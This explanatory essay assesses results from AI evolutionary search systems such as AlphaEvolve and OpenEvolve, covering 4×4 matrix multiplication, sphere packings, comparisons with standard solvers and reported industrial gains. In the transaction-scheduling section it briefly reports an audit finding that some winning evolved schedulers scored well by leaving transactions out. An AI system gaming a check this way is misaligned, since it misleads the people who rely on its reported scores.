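Whether a result is valid, beats published work, is new, and is useful are separate questions. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve on 11 problems from computer systems. On one of them, ordering database transactions with little advance information, it arrived at the best published method, so the result was valid but not an improvement. On another, it produced a load balancer 146 times as fast as a public program, but engineers at an AI company had already come up with the main idea privately. AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply 4×4 matrices, contains something new but is unlikely to make computers faster in practice. A result can also be useful without beating any published record, like the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

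### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues report that a search program evolved by AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

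Such a method has a fixed form. If the a's and b's are the entries of the two matrices and the c's are the entries of their product, then

```
m_r  = (weighted sum of the a's) · (weighted sum of the b's),   r = 1, ..., 48
c_pq = weighted sum of the m's
```

Anyone can check the matrix multiplication algorithm by expanding the brackets. In the formula for c_pq, the term a_ij · b_kl must have coefficient 1 if i = p, j = k and l = q, and coefficient 0 otherwise. This gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so the equations can be checked exactly, without a tolerance.

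Whether the result is new is a harder question. The number 48 itself goes back to 1968, when Shmuel Winograd used the identity

```
x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂
```

Here the x's come from a row of the first matrix and the y's from a column of the second. Each of the 16 entries needs two bracketed products, for 32 multiplications. Products like x₁x₂ depend only on the row and those like y₁y₂ only on the column, so the method computes each once and reuses it. This adds 8 multiplications for the rows and 8 for the columns, bringing the total to 48.

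But Winograd's identity assumes that x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so his method doesn't work on the blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's never swap the order of a product, so they work on blocks, and on blocks within blocks. Novikov and colleagues restrict their claim to recursive methods like these. They also mention that an earlier AI system found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, though only for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1.

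Even for complex numbers, AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications. The white paper says it was, but Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that a similar result had been announced before. Their sequel, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), adds that the earlier method requires complex numbers.

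AlphaEvolve's method can, as the same three mathematicians showed within weeks of the white paper. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

```
A·B = U · [ (U⁻¹·A·V) · (V⁻¹·B·W) ] · W⁻¹
```

One can therefore transform A and B, multiply the results using AlphaEvolve's method, and transform the product back. The transformations only change the weights, so the number of multiplications stays at 48. The mathematicians found a U, V and W that make every weight a rational number. Their revisions of July 2026 still list 48 as the lowest count for recursive methods, except in the special arithmetic where 47 is enough.

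The practical gain is small. If the recursion goes all the way down to single numbers, multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows takes 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, a saving of 12 per cent. But the new method needs more additions. In its leanest version, Dumas and colleagues count about 7n^2.792 operations of all kinds for matrices with n rows. The same technique brings Strassen's method down to about 5n^2.807, as Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz showed in 2017. On these counts, the new method wins only when

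```
n > (7/5)^(1/0.01487) ≈ 7 billion rows
```

No computer could store such a matrix. The method might pay off sooner where a multiplication costs far more than an addition.

Fast methods also tend to magnify rounding errors, and people have again improved on AlphaEvolve's work here. The 2026 version by Dumas and colleagues still uses 48 multiplications, but its main error bound grows like n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version. When n increases tenfold, the bound grows by a factor of about 216 instead of 425.

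### Kissing numbers in 11 dimensions

The kissing number result is just as easy to check. If all spheres have radius 1, their centres must be exactly 2 from the centre of the central sphere and at least 2 from one another. Checking the distances between AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres means comparing 175,528 pairs. The previous record was 592, so the claim to a record was also true in May 2025, but Station's agents have since beaten it with arrangements of 604.

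The lasting value of such an arrangement depends on whether it contains a pattern that people can extend, but a search that only counts spheres scores a patterned arrangement no higher than an irregular one with the same number of spheres.

### How many records AlphaEvolve beat

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them, beat it on about 20 per cent, and fell short on the rest. They suspect that many of the matched constructions are already the best possible.

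Georgiev and colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on a larger collection of 67 problems and found a similar pattern. The system matched the best known result on most of them, improved it on several and fell short of it on some. It sometimes struggled on problems without a smooth score.

Many of the improvements are tiny. Of the nine that the white paper illustrates, the largest is for packing hexagons, where the side of the outer hexagon shrank by 1.5 per cent, from 4.000 to 3.942. The smallest is for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Both are records, but it's hard to see what a mathematician could learn from the second.

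A system can also beat a record because few people have tried to. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound on one of the autocorrelation inequalities with many runs of a cheap model, which cost a few dollars in total. They acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. They think its advantage is that it can cover many problems at once with little preparation for each.

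Some of the constructions led to new mathematics. Besides the Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's results on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the researchers. The program that found the construction was too tangled to interpret, but a person could still study the construction itself. AlphaEvolve also has a "generalizer mode", in which it searches for one program that works for every problem size and scores candidates on a range of sizes. Finding such a program is harder than setting a record at one size, but the result is closer to a theorem.

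### What standard solvers find on the same problems

One test of novelty is to give the problem to existing software. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) did this for three kinds of problem from AlphaEvolve's list in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*. They used two unmodified general-purpose solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP. Some of the researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress.

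A solver of this type needs only a statement of the problem in formulas. For the task of spreading out 16 points so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible relative to the smallest, the statement fits on one line:

```
minimise t   subject to   1 ≤ |xᵢ − xⱼ|² ≤ t   for every pair of points
```

This works because scaling the whole figure doesn't change the ratio, so one can fix the smallest squared distance at 1. The solver then divides the possible arrangements into regions, calculates a limit on how good any arrangement in each region could be, and discards regions that can't contain an improvement. In principle it can therefore prove that an arrangement is the best possible, which a loop of proposals and scores never does. On hard packing problems, though, the limits are often too loose for a proof.

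| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | Standard solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in the plane, squared distance ratio | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, outer side | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, outer side | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

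The solvers beat AlphaEvolve on all five, and Berthold and colleagues confirmed the results with AlphaEvolve's own checking code. The solvers also improved eight records from before AlphaEvolve on similar problems. They often found the hexagon solutions in only minutes.

These results weaken AlphaEvolve's claim to new knowledge on such problems, since a specialist with a standard tool could have broken the same records, although nobody had. Berthold and colleagues say that language models helped draw attention to classical problems that their own field had not revisited for some time. They also chose problems that can be stated compactly in formulas, so the comparison doesn't cover matrix multiplication or Nikodym sets. The hexagons also took expertise, because someone had to work out how to express in equations that two rotated hexagons don't overlap.

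Solvers can also score better when the check is loose. They normally accept constraint violations of up to about a millionth, and their solutions tend to include such violations where these improve the score. In a follow-up paper, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) therefore tightened the tolerance and adjusted every solution until it passed in ordinary computer arithmetic with no tolerance. They found smaller ellipses that hold 9 and 15 equal circles, a problem on which the last reported record dated from 2007. The new ellipse for nine circles is about 1 per cent smaller.

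At least six groups now send new records to the website that collects these packings. Records are broken so often, and by such different methods, that one more is weak evidence that a system can do something others can't. The methods also overlap, since the program OpenEvolve found for the 26 circles calls a standard optimization routine.

### AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google

For software that a company runs every day, being useful matters more than being new. The white paper reports four uses at Google:

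| Use | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of all computing capacity | Simulation on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measurements across the whole fleet |
| Multiplying matrices to train Gemini | Kernel 23% faster on average, total training time 1% shorter | Timing on real chips, with half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
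| Attention on GPUs, for one heavily used model | 32% faster, with surrounding code 15% faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all inputs |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Removes unnecessary bits | Validation by the chip's designers |

The data-centre rule is short enough to explain in full. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

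```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

and the scheduler favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c = m. The rule therefore prefers a machine on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c = m = 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so m = 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A. If it went to B, the next such job would take B's last processors and leave 64 gigabytes that no other job could use.

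This is the best-supported of the four gains because Google measured it during the search, on new workloads and in live use. The simulator's results also matched those from the fleet. A bad rule could have done little harm, since it only ranks machines the scheduler has already found capable of running the job.

The kernel result shows that a large gain in a test can be much smaller in use. The kernel became 23 per cent faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent, though even 1 per cent of the training cost is a lot of money. If "23 per cent faster" means that the kernel does 23 per cent more work per second, its running time falls by about 19 per cent, so it would have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

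AlphaEvolve's circuit change was valid and went into an upcoming chip. But tools used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve only made it earlier.

### The May 2026 review

A year later, Novikov and colleagues listed many more uses, at Google and at its cloud customers:

| Use | What the number measures | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Errors in detecting genetic variants | 30% fewer |
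| Power grids | How often a neural network finds a workable solution | From 14% to over 88% |
| Natural disasters | Accuracy of risk predictions over 20 categories | Up 5% |
| Quantum computing | Error of circuits, against conventionally optimized ones | 10 times lower |
| Spanner, Google's database | Data written to storage per unit requested | 20% less |
| Compilers | Storage that software takes up | Nearly 9% less |
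| Klarna (payments) | Training speed of a large model | Doubled |
| FM Logistic | Routing efficiency | Up 10.4% |
| WPP (advertising) | Accuracy, against manual optimization | Up 10% |
| Schrödinger (chemistry software) | Training and running speed of molecular models | About 4 times faster |

Google published all these figures itself, with supporting comments from staff at Schrödinger and at PacBio, which makes the sequencing machines. The review gives little or no detail about the baselines, the test data or the variation between measurements. This matters most for the speed-ups, because doubling training speed is impressive if experts had already tuned the code but ordinary otherwise, and only Klarna knows how well tuned its model was.

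Some of the numbers also describe an intermediate step. The power-grid figure counts workable solutions from a neural network. Having more of them reduces the need for resource-intensive correction afterwards, but the review doesn't report how much time or electricity this saved. FM Logistic's improvement saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the 10.4 per cent refers to distance, the routes total roughly 145,000 kilometres a year, so the application was modest in size.

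### *Barbarians at the Gate*

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have published far more about their baselines. Different students worked on the 11 tasks in summer 2025, mostly with OpenEvolve, and each search took at most 12 hours and about $20. Most of the evolved programs matched or beat the best known method, but one, for compressing a model's weights, did 14.2 per cent worse on the main measure of quality.

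The sizes of several gains depend on where in the paper one looks:

| Task | Baseline | Gain in the overview table | Gain in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing for language models | A company's private program | 2 times faster | 5 times faster |
| Reordering tables for queries to a language model | Published algorithm | 3.9 times faster | 3 times faster |
| Ordering transactions known in advance | SMF, a published rule for a harder setting | 20% | 34% |
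| Using cheap cloud machines in several regions | The researchers' own extension of a published policy | 26% lower cost | 26%, about 30% or 48% |

Some of these pairs may come from different measures or different runs, but the paper doesn't reconcile them. For the load balancer, the detailed timings support the larger figure. Load balancing is needed in language models that are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each word. Busy experts need copies on several GPUs, and a program has to redistribute them whenever demand changes. DeepSeek's open-source program takes about 540 milliseconds to do this, the private program takes 19.6, and OpenEvolve's takes 3.7.

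Most of the gain over DeepSeek's program therefore comes from a change that was already in the private program. Both the private program and the one OpenEvolve found replace a slow loop with a zigzag, which deals out the experts from busiest to least busy across the GPUs, reversing direction after each round. The models behind OpenEvolve had almost certainly never seen the private code, so the search reinvented the zigzag independently. This is good evidence of what the search can do, but it also suggests that the published record may lag behind what engineers already use.

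The 34 per cent gain in transaction scheduling has a different weakness. SMF has to work quickly and without exact information about which data each transaction will read or write, whereas the evolved program gets all the information in advance and may take much longer. No published method existed for that easier setting. The program's printed code at least can't leave transactions out, as Oved and colleagues later found winning schedulers doing, because it only reorders a complete list. The later audit weakens Cheng and colleagues' argument that computer systems suit this kind of search because correctness is relatively easy to verify.

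The clearest improvement on published work is a policy for using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. Each job has a deadline, and the policy must decide when to pay for a reliable machine instead. The baseline, from a paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2024, compares a job's progress with a fixed schedule and takes any available cheap machine when the job falls behind. Each switch takes set-up time, so a series of short-lived machines leaves the job even further behind. The evolved policy tracks how long cheap machines have recently lasted and waits for a stable one if there is time to spare. It saved 7 per cent more than the baseline on average, and up to 16.7 per cent more on some workloads, while meeting every deadline.

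This was a genuinely different idea, tested against a strong rival. However, the final score covers all the workload records, including the 30 per cent used to give the search feedback. The result also comes from a simulator, and a cloud provider's real machines might become unavailable in patterns that the records don't contain.

The Berkeley team has since reported larger gains. SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In* describes tests of three open-source systems on ten problems and reports a 13-fold speed-up in load balancing and savings of 35 per cent in cloud scheduling. These figures come from an expanded study, so they don't settle which of the earlier ones was right.

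### What outsiders have been able to check

Mathematical constructions are the easiest results to trust, because a reader can check the finished object without knowing how anyone found it. Dumas and colleagues took apart and rebuilt AlphaEvolve's published matrix method, which they would have struggled to do if it were wrong. Other systems have independently reached the same scores. Liu and colleagues report, for example, that EvoX matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical tasks within 100 iterations.

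The searches themselves are harder to reproduce. Google has not disclosed how many iterations AlphaEvolve used for its white paper, so Liu and colleagues could not compare costs. Georgiev and colleagues released code for their experiments and expect that others can repeat the results with enough attempts. Google Cloud customers can now try to do so, though with newer models than those used for the original records.

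Outsiders can check only some results from simulators. They can rerun an evolved scheduler if the simulator and workloads are public, and the audit by Oved and colleagues shows how much that can reveal. But they can't repeat the comparison between the load balancer and a private program. Outsiders can also rerun timings of public code. Such reruns confirmed part of the gain in Shopify's template engine and refuted the results reported for Sakana AI's kernels. Karpathy's nanochat changes are public too, but the evidence that they carried over to a larger model comes from his own training runs.

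The evidence for the gains at Google and its customers comes from the companies themselves. A company that installs a new scheduling rule on all its machines has good reason to measure the effect carefully, so the 0.7 per cent figure is probably about right, but nobody outside Google can check it. The white paper prints the rule, so another data-centre operator could test it on different machines, though it might do worse there because AlphaEvolve tailored it to Google's workloads.
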